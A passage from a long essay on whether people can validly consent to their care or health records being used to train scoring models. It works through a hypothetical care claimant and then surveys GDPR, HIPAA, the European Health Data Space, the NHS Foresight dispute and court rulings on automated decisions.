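Some researchers think the debate looks too narrowly at what one party does to another. Fisher introduced the term "structural coercion" in 2013. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* uses it for the way the wider social and economic context "compels individuals to enrol in research". People with little access to treatment may join a trial to get it, though nobody has threatened them. This describes Joan's position well, since only one agency will pay for her care. But she is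 in that position whatever form she signs, even one she would sign gladly, so a test based on it would void almost every agreement she makes. Structural coercion is a better argument for protecting Joan in ways that don't depend on her signature than for voiding her consent.

### When refusing costs a little, or nothing

The agency might attach a smaller penalty to refusal. Suppose Joan's care renews automatically if she signs, while people who refuse must fill in a three-hour form every year. For most people, filling in the form is a reasonable alternative to signing, so this would not be coercion under Wertheimer's test. But a claimant who can't hold a pen or concentrate for long might miss the deadline and lose the care, so for that claimant the requirement is close to the original threat.

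The agency could also reward agreement, for example with two extra hours of care a week for a year. Nobody who refuses would receive less than the baseline, so the usual worry is undue inducement. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (2026) separates three senses of that term. A large incentive may distort people's view of the risks, lead ineligible people to hide facts that would exclude them, or be so hard to resist that the choice is less voluntary. Concealment matters little here because the agency wants every claimant's records. The other two problems could affect someone who is short of care.

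Yet Joan might weigh the risk correctly and still sign. The reward is worth 104 hours to her. Suppose the finished model will cut the average claimant's hours by six a week, or 312 a year. It will make that cut whether or not her record is in the data, so she loses almost nothing by accepting. If all 1,000 claimants reason this way and sign, the agency pays out 104,000 hours once and saves 312,000 every year. Although each claimant's decision was sensible, together they are much worse off than if they had all refused, because the agency could not have built the model without their data.

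Exploitation describes this better than inducement does. Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001), in *Exploitation*, define it as taking unfair advantage of someone. The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that exploitation can leave both sides better off and still be unfair. An exploited person may know the terms and accept them freely, so exploitation doesn't by itself invalidate consent. The agency can therefore have Joan's valid consent and still be treating her badly. Better terms, such as a limit on how far the model can cut anyone's hours, might fix that where a clearer form won't.

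If Joan really loses nothing by refusing, and believes this, her agreement is neither coerced nor induced. She may have reason to doubt it. The Belmont Report, American research ethics guidelines quoted in *Medication assisted treatment (MAT) in criminal justice settings as a double-edged sword*, warns of unjustifiable pressure when people in authority urge a course of action. If the assessor hands Joan the form during the visit that decides her hours, she may sign to keep the assessor friendly. Genetic researchers face a similar difficulty when they take blood from people who are acutely ill. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* advises them to say repeatedly that care does not depend on taking part, and to check that people have understood. The care agency could go further by having someone other than the assessor ask Joan after she has received her award, and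 by never showing assessors the answers.

People with a rare condition would still face one disadvantage if they kept their records out, because the model might then fit them badly. The same could happen to any group that refuses together. The agency doesn't impose this as a penalty, but it makes the problem serious by replacing the assessor's judgement with the model's output. Zimmerman might compare the agency to the employer who stops people building boats. The agency could reduce the pressure to consent by keeping human assessment available to anyone who wants it.

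### Agreeing to a rule that nobody has seen

The agency can tell Joan which records it will use, what label the model will learn and what decision it will inform. It can't tell her what rule the model will apply, because the model hasn't been trained yet. If assessors awarded an average of 40 hours to people living alone and 28 to otherwise similar people living with an adult relative, the model may learn to subtract 12 hours for a relative in the home. Neither Joan nor the agency can be sure of that figure when she signs, since it also depends on everyone else's records. Even Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, writes that he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

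*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) divides the difficulty with consent into problems of scope, temporality and autonomy. The paper is mainly about AI that generates text, sound and images, so its argument needs some adjustment for a model that produces a number of hours.

The scope of consent is hard to define because people can't foresee what their data will make possible. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks may later hear a synthetic version of their voice endorsing a politician. Joan's agreement is easier to limit, because the agency can promise that the model will produce only a figure for hours. She still can't foresee what someone might infer from the details behind that figure. For instance, notes about missed meals and poor sleep could suggest depression, even though nobody had recorded it.

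The temporality problem is that Joan signs once, but the use of her records has no clear end. Her data may go on affecting the model after she withdraws, and the agency may retrain or adapt it. Joan agreed to let the agency learn from assessors' judgements, but once the model starts setting hours, its awards may go into the files and become labels for the next version. After several rounds, the agency would be training mostly on earlier models' decisions. Pistilli and Trevelin call this weakening link between a permission and later uses "consent decay".

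### How a yes can narrow later choices

We usually value consent because it gives people control over their lives. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that consent to AI training can have the opposite effect, because it authorises systems that may later restrict the same person's choices. They call this the autonomy trap and describe three ways it works.

One problem is a feedback loop between how a system represents someone and how others then treat her. Suppose the model cuts Joan's hours to 28. With fewer visits, she gives up cooking and going out, and her next assessment records that she does neither. If the model classifies this as a settled, simple routine, it may keep her hours low. The record then looks like evidence for the original cut, even though the cut helped produce it.

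Prediction can also constrain people directly. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of lenders, who learn from people's financial histories and then use the results to limit their access to credit or housing. Under the 12-hour deduction, Joan would lose almost a third of her care if she lived with a relative. If her sister wanted to move in, an assessor could note that the sister worked nights and couldn't help, but the model might have no field for that. Joan would then have to choose between living with her sister and keeping those hours, a choice she did not face when she signed.

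The remaining mechanism concerns synthetic versions of a person, such as a cloned voice used to say things that conflict with the person's values. It is barely relevant to a model that only sets hours.

Many valid agreements narrow later choices, so that alone doesn't make Joan's agreement invalid. Someone who takes out a mortgage has less freedom to change jobs for 25 years, but knows the monthly payment and can decide whether the house is worth it. Joan, by contrast, doesn't know which of her future choices will reduce her hours, and the agency can change how those choices affect her hours each time it retrains the model.

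A harder objection is that a person's consent usually doesn't cause her own later constraint, although Pistilli and Trevelin write as if it does. Unless Joan's record is unusual enough for the model to memorise, the model would deduct the 12 hours even if she had refused. The claimants' consent constrains them as a group.

The agency also narrows Joan's choices by scoring her, and it could train the model without scoring her. If she could ask for a person to set her hours, she could avoid the model's decision even after it had been trained on her records. So the autonomy trap doesn't invalidate every agreement to training, but it undermines the agency's claim that by signing the training form, Joan accepted whatever hours the model later gives her.

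In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) allow for this gap by dividing participation into three steps. People first have to be informed, then able to agree or refuse, and only then can they have agency, some power to shape the outcome. They interviewed 12 people, including activists and data workers, so the three steps are more a proposal than a finding. In Joan's case, the third step might give her a say in whether living with a relative should count at all.

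### How much does a valid yes have to specify?

On the strictest view, Joan authorises only the uses the agency has described to her. Her consent would cover training this model on this label to set hours. If the agency later wanted to look for fraud in the same records, it would have to ask again. Consent this specific is a strong defence against function creep.

The best objection is that full disclosure becomes impractical as the amount to disclose grows. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that Barbara Koenig foresaw this while designing genetic testing in the 1990s. If counselling a patient about one condition took an hour, no clinic could spend that long on each condition in a large panel. Koenig calls the focus on consent in research "the modern equivalent of a fetish". Asking for consent more often may not help either. Solove cites research by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler in which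 making people click "I agree" beside contract terms raised readership by only 1%.

A supporter of specific consent can reply that Joan needs only the facts likely to change her answer. She should know who will use the model, for what decision, and whether her hours could fall. These facts fit on a page, and the agency knows them before training. It could also train a first version on volunteers' records and publish the weights, then ask everyone else for consent. The weights would change as more records came in, but Joan would at least have seen an early version of the rule before she answered.

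Under broad consent, Joan would instead agree to a whole class of uses, such as improving care planning, and leave an oversight committee to approve each one. *Patients to learn from*, which discusses hospitals that combine research with care, calls this "consent for governance". On this view, what Joan can't know about the model matters less because she is agreeing to a procedure, and she can find out who sits on the committee and what it has refused.

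"Improving care planning" might include cutting Joan's hours. A research biobank that stores tissue samples doesn't usually decide how much help its donors get, but the care agency does, and it has a budget to protect. If the agency also picks the committee, Joan has in effect agreed to whatever uses the agency wants. Defenders of broad consent can answer by making the committee independent, including claimants among its members and letting it stop a model. They would also have to list some uses that no committee could approve. With those safeguards this is a good answer, but it relies on the committee rather than Joan's consent to protect her.

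Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, question the aim of telling people everything. They argue that consent can't be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. They treat consent as a waiver, by which someone sets aside particular claims against others in a controlled way. A surgeon normally has a duty not to cut people open. A patient who consents to an appendectomy waives that duty for one operation and keeps all her other claims, including the claim to competent surgery.

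On this account, Joan needs to understand which claims she is giving up, which is much easier than understanding a model. She would waive her claim that the agency use her assessments only to plan her care, but keep her claims to an award that reflects her needs, to reasons for it and to an appeal. The agency would owe her an honest explanation of which claims she is waiving and which she is keeping. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded University of Oxford seminar, Sreenivasan goes further and argues that people can give valid consent without understanding the standard disclosure.

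The waiver account is weak in that it depends on what claims people have to begin with. If the agency may already use assessments for any official purpose, Joan has nothing to waive and signing the form changes nothing. And if she is worried about a later cut in her hours, she may feel that a form about secondary use doesn't address that. Manson and O'Neill could reply that a waiver ought to work this way. Since Joan never waived her claim to a fair award, the agency can't use her signature to defend an unfair one. I find no better answer to the problem of the unknown rule, since the agency doesn't have to predict the weights if it remains answerable for their effects.

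### Do claimants owe their records?

*An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, published in 2013 by Faden, Kass, Goodman and colleagues, describes the obligations in a health care system that studies its own routine work and uses the results to improve care. Faden and colleagues thought the usual line between research and practice had become hard to defend. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* lists the framework's seven obligations. They include respecting patients' rights and dignity, avoiding non-clinical risks and burdens, addressing health inequalities, and learning continuously. Another, which patients share, is to contribute to the common purpose of improving the system.

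The case for such a duty rests largely on reciprocity. *Do people have an ethical obligation to share their health information?* summarises the arguments that taking part is good for society, that people benefit when others take part, and that the resulting knowledge is a public good. If assessors have learned from earlier claimants how multiple sclerosis progresses, Joan's present care already benefits from other people's records, and it could seem unfair for her to withhold her own.

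*What makes public health studies ethical?* says that this duty holds only "under limited conditions", and *Do people have an ethical obligation to share their health information?* ties it to low risk for the individual and possible benefits for everyone. The institution has duties too. *Genomic testing in healthcare* reports Kass and Faden's view that respect for patients requires engaging them, being open about what the system is learning, and putting the lessons into practice.

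One objection is that Joan may be helping to build something the agency will use against her. One way this could happen is through an accurate finding. Suppose the agency has a fixed budget and the model's results show that Joan needs 36 hours, while a man who can't turn over in bed has been getting far too few. She loses four hours and he gains them. That is bad for Joan, but she had no claim to more than a fair share. A duty to contribute can survive such a result, since it would be strange for reciprocity to lapse whenever an accurate finding went against someone.

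If the agency uses the model to cut the total hours of care, or to find grounds for turning people down, the common purpose is gone, and so is the reason for the duty. An agency could dispute this, because the framework's common purpose includes improving the "value" of care, and any saving could be described as value. The framework's obligations to avoid burdening patients and to reduce inequality count against that reading. Before it appeals to a duty, the agency should therefore have to show that the hours it takes from some claimants will go to others, since Joan can't check this from home and shouldn't have to assume it.

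If Joan has a duty to share her records, the agency might be justified in using them without asking. But if it asks and threatens to stop her care unless she agrees, her signature still isn't valid consent. *What makes public health studies ethical?* appeals to solidarity among people who depend on each other rather than to what individual patients owe. Solidarity seems a better basis for a care model because it would also require other people to share the loss when the model is wrong about Joan.

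### Less force for a doubtful yes

Solove thinks most efforts to fix privacy consent will fail, because people don't read notices, can't assess the risks and often have no real alternative. He would accept that such consent is "murky" and let it authorise less. An organisation that relied on it would get a weak licence, which regulators could find invalid, and would have four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks.

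Solove uses AI training as his example for reasonable expectations. Today an organisation can often add a line about training to its privacy notice and treat people as having agreed, whether by opt-out or opt-in. Under Solove's proposal, that line would have no effect if people wouldn't reasonably expect the use. Joan expects the agency to read her assessments when it plans her care, but she may not expect it to use them to train a system that helps set other people's care hours.

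The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to a public agency, because Solove is thinking mainly of companies and their customers. An agency can't put Joan's interests ahead of every other claimant's, but it could put the interests of claimants as a group ahead of its own convenience or savings. That would rule out the 104-hour bargain.

Solove also warns that opt-in may embolden organisations to do more with the data because it looks more legitimate than opt-out. Replacing postcards with signed forms could carry the same risk. He points to cookie banners, where people click "accept" to make the box disappear and companies get documented consent. He doesn't measure whether companies become bolder, and a form that Joan can safely refuse is still better than one she never sees. But his warning is a good reason not to rely on the signature alone.

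Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, replies that Solove concedes too much. Solove would require stricter methods of asking only as the risk rises, and Elvy finds it unclear where high risk begins. She argues that any organisation relying on consent should obtain it meaningfully at every level of risk. She is encouraged by American courts that examine online contracts from the consumer's side. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion*, for example, the court would not presume that someone who clicked a box knew about terms further down the page. The two positions are fairly compatible in Joan's case, because the agency can ask her properly, as Elvy wants, and still get only a limited licence.

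### Conditions that an outsider could check

An auditor can't look into Joan's mind, but could check most of what her consent depends on.

| Condition for relying on consent to training | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Refusing costs no care, money or time | Compare the hours, waits and paperwork of people who refused and people who agreed, at similar levels of need |
| Nobody who decides Joan's care asks for her agreement or sees her answer | Inspect staff roles, dates and access logs |
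| People know that their care doesn't depend on signing, that the model will set their hours, and that their hours may fall | Put these points to a random sample a week later |
| The permission covers a named label, decision and user, and it expires | Compare each new version and use with the form |
| People can have a person set their hours and can appeal | Count the requests, the delays and the awards that change |
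| The agency is not buying the group's records for less than the group stands to lose | Publish the expected change in total hours before asking |

The agency should not rely on any signature if refusal brings a penalty, or if most people in the sample think it does. Any pass mark for the questions would be somewhat arbitrary, but if four in ten signers believed they would have lost their care by refusing, better wording on the form could not make the agreement valid. If almost nobody refuses, the auditor would need to interview some claimants to find out whether they are content or afraid.

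Failing the test on human assessment has a narrower effect. Joan may still have validly agreed to training, but the agency can't present that agreement as consent to the model's awards. If the group stands to lose far more than it receives, the problem is exploitation, which the agency has to fix by changing the terms.

Some agencies won't be able to meet the condition on refusal, perhaps because a model missing too many records would work poorly for the people who most need it. They may still have a good case for using the records. If so, they should argue openly that the public benefit justifies it, and stop asking Joan for a signature she isn't free to withhold.

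## What does the law require, and where does it do without consent?

If Joan's care agency were in the European Union, it could probably train its model without her consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, lists six legal grounds for using someone's data, and consent is one of them. An organisation needs a ground for each purpose, so the ground that lets the agency keep a file on Joan doesn't automatically let it train a model on the file or score her.

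Recording data raises the fewest legal problems. Hospitals have a duty to keep notes, and a welfare office can't pay a benefit without a file on the claimant, so neither needs consent. People instead get rights over what is in the file. Under the GDPR, they can see their records and make the organisation correct errors. American patients can see their records and ask for changes. A claimant who gets a false fraud finding corrected before training keeps it out of the model's training data.

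### Grounds for training without consent

A private insurer would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people in the data. Public authorities can't use that ground for their official tasks. Joan's agency would instead rely on the ground that covers tasks in the public interest, which needs a basis in EU or national law. It could point to the statute that requires it to assess people's needs, though Joan could argue that a duty to assess her doesn't include using her file to build a system for assessing everyone else.

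Joan's assessments are also health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to use unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Others cover managing health and social care systems, and scientific research or statistics, where EU or national law allows the use and protects people. The agency needs both a legal ground and an exception, and it may have both without asking for her consent.

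The agency also has to respect purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose. The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation takes precautions, such as replacing names with codes. An agency that trains a model to set people's hours can't comfortably call the training statistics, even though training finds patterns across many people. Under recital 162, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, statistical results should not support "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person". Calling the training research is easier if the agency is actually studying whether the model works, but using the model on Joan afterwards is a separate purpose and needs its own legal ground.

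### If the agency asks anyway

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it requires a clear affirmative act, so silence doesn't count. Not returning Allegheny County's opt-out postcard would therefore not be consent in Europe, and a European county running the same opt-out would need another legal basis for using the data.

Under Article 7(4), a court judging whether consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether the organisation made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Joan's care doesn't need the model, so if she signed under threat of losing that care, her consent would almost certainly not count as free.

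Recital 43 goes further. Consent should not be a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, particularly a public authority, even if the organisation has threatened no one. This isn't an absolute bar, although the recital taken alone would be as sweeping as a test based on structural coercion. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave the example of a town that offers residents emails about roadworks. A resident can validly consent because nobody loses anything by declining.

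European law can set such a strict test for consent because an organisation that fails it can rely on other legal grounds. The test protects Joan from being held to doubtful consent, but it can also leave her without an effective way to refuse. If the agency relied on her consent, she could withdraw it at any time. If it relies on its public task, she can only object, for reasons specific to her situation, and the agency can override the objection if it shows compelling grounds. When the purpose is research and the agency needs the data for a public-interest task, she loses even the right to object.

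The agency would still have to tell her about the new purpose before using her data for it. An organisation that got her records from somewhere else can skip this if telling everyone would take disproportionate effort. The UK's version of the GDPR now extends a similar exemption to researchers who collected the data themselves.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI to the GDPR. The proposal would confirm that developing an AI system can be a legitimate interest, and would give people an unconditional right to object when an organisation relies on that ground. That right wouldn't apply to an agency that relies on its public task. The proposal would also allow some health data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep such data out, but this wouldn't cover a hospital whose training set consists of health data.

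### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, which came into force in March 2025, creates a separate route to health records. Researchers, companies and public bodies will apply to a national health data access body for a permit and work on de-identified records inside a secure computing environment. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

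Secondary use doesn't require consent, but Article 71 lets people opt out of it at any time, without giving a reason, and reverse that choice later. An opt-out affects only permits issued after it. If a woman opts out in June 2029, a company that got its permit in May can keep using her record, but one that gets its permit in July can't. Member states can override opt-outs for certain public bodies and public-interest research if the applicant can't get the data in time by other means.

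The regulation forbids permit holders from using the records to make decisions that harm the people in them, including raising their insurance premiums or refusing them cover. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a company trains a model on the records and then uses it to judge the same people with fresh data from its own files. The later decision uses the records only indirectly, through the model's weights.

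This opt-out is much stronger than a right to object, but it covers only data that pass through the permit system. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records, under its own legal grounds, doesn't need a permit.

### Training in the United States

Under American health privacy law, the rules for using a patient's data depend mostly on the purpose of the use. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. As EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) sets out, these organisations may use identifiable records without the patient's authorisation for treatment, payment, health care operations and some other approved purposes.

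"Operations" is a wide category that includes assessing and improving quality, managing costs across a population, detecting fraud and setting premiums. A hospital can therefore train a model on past admissions to find patients likely to return within 30 days, without asking any of them. The main limit is that quality work counts as research if its primary purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge, and research needs either patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board. Two hospitals could do the same calculations on the same kind of records, and only the one that set out to publish a general finding would need authorisation or a waiver.

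HIPAA also stops applying once an organisation has de-identified the records. The organisation can hire an expert to certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or use the "safe harbor" method and remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, most postcodes, and every part of a date except the year. A hospital can then give the records to a model developer without the patients' authorisation. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, doubts that removal always works. It describes a Google project whose team had a process for removing identifiers but overlooked X-rays that showed patients' jewellery.

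Patients can ask a hospital to restrict how it uses their records, but the hospital can usually refuse. Under HIPAA's counterpart to Article 7(4), a provider generally can't make treatment depend on signing an authorisation. This protects people only when the provider needs an authorisation, which it seldom does for training. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a welfare office that neither provides nor pays for health care.

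### Foresight: 57 million records and a Covid-19 promise

The largest known dispute over training on health records without asking patients took place in England. In May 2025, researchers at King's College London and University College London announced that they were training a model, Foresight, on de-identified National Health Service (NHS) records covering about 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives figures of 51 million patients and 13 billion events, so the exact number of people whose records were used is uncertain.

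Foresight models a medical history as a sequence of events, much as a language model models a sentence as a sequence of words. Given a diabetes diagnosis, a prescription and a hospital admission, it estimates which coded event comes next. It can repeat this step to generate a possible future for the patient, and it can estimate risks by generating many such futures. If 80 of 1,000 simulated futures included a heart attack, the estimated risk would be 8%. Because every event in a record serves as a training label, a consent form could not name one specific outcome that the model would learn to predict.

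The announcement described predictions for "patient groups", but *Foresight*, a set of slides by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025), describes a model that predicts outcomes from one patient's coded history. The poster listed risk prediction and patient stratification among the model's applications. The research model has not been used to decide anyone's care. If the NHS adopted one like it, it would have been trained on data from almost everyone it scored.

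The trouble concerned records held by general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who have the fullest account of most people's health. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is the legal controller of its patients' records, so it decides how they are shared and is responsible for that sharing. In 2020 the health secretary directed the NHS to collect GP data for Covid-19 purposes. According to NHS England's *Transparency notice GPES data for pandemic planning and research COVID 19*, the chairs of the Joint GP IT Committee had themselves asked for a quick solution during the pandemic. The committee represents the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP).

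Five years later the same committee complained that nobody had told it the data were training an AI model. It asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, as Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported in June 2025. Kamila Hawthorne, the college's chair, said in an RCGP statement (2025) that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for". Patients hadn't given permission for the Covid-19 collection either, because a ministerial direction had made their consent unnecessary, but they had been able to rely on its stated purpose.

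### The defence of Foresight

The researchers' best argument was that a model meant to help all patients needs training data that covers all their conditions. Chris Tomlinson, one of the project's leaders, made this argument in NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). National data would include minority groups and rare diseases that research often leaves out, and Feldman's work on rare types supports the argument. It is a good reason for wanting everyone's data, but it doesn't show that predicting everyone's future health is a Covid-19 purpose. According to the same announcement, the model was restricted to Covid-related research, and its developers hoped to widen the scope responsibly.

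NHS England defended the process in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), saying that the work fell under a data sharing agreement with a research consortium and that a professional group of GPs had reviewed the agreement. Only approved researchers could enter the secure environment, and staff checked any results before export. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the computing power, had no access to the records or the model.

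The claim about the GPs' review looks weaker given the dates. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO from a privacy campaign group, quotes NHS England minutes that date the reviews to June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023. The GPs had apparently reviewed a broad agreement on heart disease and Covid-19, under which the consortium's own board later approved the AI project. medConfidential is openly hostile to the people involved, but it took this point from the minutes.

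The complaint also disputes how well de-identification hid patients' identities. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, but left the dates of medical events. A woman who has given birth three times probably has a unique set of dates, and anyone who knew them could find the rest of her history. Records like these would fail HIPAA's safe harbor standard, which requires the removal of such dates. Under UK law they normally remain personal data, though the science secretary, Peter Kyle, had called them "anonymised" in the May announcement.

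Patients could opt out in two ways. The GP dataset left out those who had told their GP practice not to release their records. It still included those who had used the national opt-out, because that opt-out had an exception for pandemic work. medConfidential accepts the exception for real pandemic research. If Foresight was something else, the project had used the records of people who had explicitly refused.

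### Where Foresight stands

The pause led NHS England to bar new projects under the consortium's agreement and to send those still under review to its independent advisers. Both changes were in place by 5 June 2025, according to the minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). medConfidential reports that the advisers at first declined to support most of these projects.

The ICO's conclusions are hard to establish because its report does not appear to be public. In September 2025, the ICO also withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO found NHS England, rather than the research body Health Data Research UK, to be the controller, and accepted NHS England's view that the project concerned Covid-19.

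NHS England still lists Foresight as paused. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the researchers have not submitted it for fresh approval. In an August 2026 preprint, the researchers disclosed that they had already trained several versions, including one on the full training set, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment. So the pause stopped further work, but only after they had trained the model on the records. Whether anyone can remove the records' influence from a trained model is a separate technical problem.

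Under directions in force since 10 February 2026, the government also allows the GP data to be used for what NHS England's *GP data for consented research service* calls "consented research". People who have joined an approved study can have their GP records linked to it, and someone can advise on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) mentions three studies, which must meet further conditions before they receive data. medConfidential regards this as breaking the Covid-only promise. The new purpose is stricter than the old one in one respect, because it requires participants' agreement. Foresight wouldn't qualify, because patients were never asked for theirs.

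### Scoring and the right not to be judged by a machine alone

The GDPR treats some scoring more strictly than training. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

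Organisations often argue that their model only produces a score and that somebody else decides. The EU's Court of Justice considered this argument in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the decisions.

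The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

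If the model sets Joan's hours by itself, the decision plainly falls under Article 22. It is doubtful that her consent would be valid, because the agency is a public authority, so the agency would need a law that authorises automated awards based on health data. Such a law would let it score her without her consent. Alternatively, the agency could avoid Article 22 by having an assessor make the decision, but the assessor must have the authority to depart from the model's figure and must really consider doing so.

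It is hard to check whether assessors are exercising their own judgment. Suppose they award the model's figure in 95 cases out of 100. They may be approving it without thought, or the model may have learned well from their past awards. Signatures on the final awards would not show which, but an auditor could ask assessors to write down their own figure before seeing the model's, then count how often they keep it when the two differ.

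Article 22 might not apply to a score like Hello Baby's. The score leads to an offer of help that a family can decline, so a court could find that its effect isn't significant enough. The organisation would then need only an ordinary legal basis for scoring the family.

### An explanation after the decision

In February 2025 the same court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what people can find out about how they were scored. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found CK's finances inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, resisted explaining it, citing trade secrecy.

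The court held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how much the result would have changed with different personal data could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

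This would help Joan with the rule nobody could tell her about when she signed. The agency might have to explain that the model subtracts 12 hours because she lives with a relative, and she could then argue that her sister works nights. But she would get the explanation only after the award, so she could use it to contest the score but not to refuse being scored.

### Changes in Britain and the EU

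The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions, and most of its changes were in force by April 2026, according to the law firm newsletter *Data Matters April 2026* (Bevan Brittan, 2026). The old restrictions largely survive for decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. For other decisions, an organisation can generally let a model make a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them respond, and provides a human review on request. An English welfare office could therefore let a fraud model that uses no health data suspend a claim, and the claimant's rights to these safeguards would begin after the decision. The ICO (2026) plans a code of practice on AI and more work on automated decisions, which may settle how much human involvement counts as meaningful.

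The EU's AI Act adds duties about the quality of systems, but no general requirement of consent. Its high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits and services, including health care, and systems that insurers use to price health and life cover. Providers of these systems will have to document where their training data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Organisations that use the systems will have to tell the people affected and assign competent staff to oversee the results. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

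### American rules on scoring

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22 and, as EPIC points out, no general federal AI law. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical software for safety, but Congress exempted certain tools that support clinicians' decisions, provided the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on that recommendation. Neither the review nor the exemption requires the patient's consent.

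Several states have regulated insurers instead. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. AI can assist, but it must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. Texas bars the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually. These laws generally don't cover health plans that large employers fund themselves. An insurer can also comply with all three without telling a patient that it trained a model on her claims.

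People who receive public benefits have an older protection, the right to due process. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the Constitution entitles welfare recipients to a hearing before the state ends their payments. In 2016 a federal court in Idaho applied due process to a formula that set care budgets for disabled adults, and found it too unreliable to use as it stood. If Joan lived in the United States, she could bring a similar challenge to her award, but not to the use of her assessments in training.

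### Trained on and scored without being asked

In each of these cases, an organisation can lawfully do both without the person's consent if it meets the other conditions of the law it relies on.

| Person | Basis for training | Basis for scoring | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient of an American hospital that predicts readmissions | Health care operations | Treatment or operations | Ask for a restriction, which the hospital can refuse |
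| Insured Californian whose insurer screens treatment requests | Health care operations | Payment, but a qualified clinician must decide a medical denial | Appeal the denial |
| EU claimant whose assessor uses a score as advice | Public task and the social care exception | The same grounds, because a person decides | Object, and ask what data the agency holds |
| EU claimant whose hours a model sets | Public task and the social care exception | A specific law with safeguards | Object to the training, get an explanation and contest the award |
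| English claimant flagged by a fraud model without health data | Public task | Public task, with safeguards after the decision | Respond and ask for human review |

Only the EU claimant whose hours a model sets can be sure that a legislature has specifically approved the automated decision. In the other cases, a hospital, insurer or agency can decide to use a model under its existing powers, and may mention the model only in a privacy notice.

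## How many people refuse when they can, and do they know they can?

Patients in England can refuse some of the uses of their records that the law allows without their consent. Since May 2018, they have been able to use a national data opt-out to tell the health service not to share their confidential information for purposes beyond their own care, such as research and planning. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* counts the people who have opted out. NHS Digital ran the health service's data systems until it merged into NHS England in 2023. Where the opt-out applied, NHS Digital removed the person's full record before releasing a dataset and told the recipient how many patients were missing.

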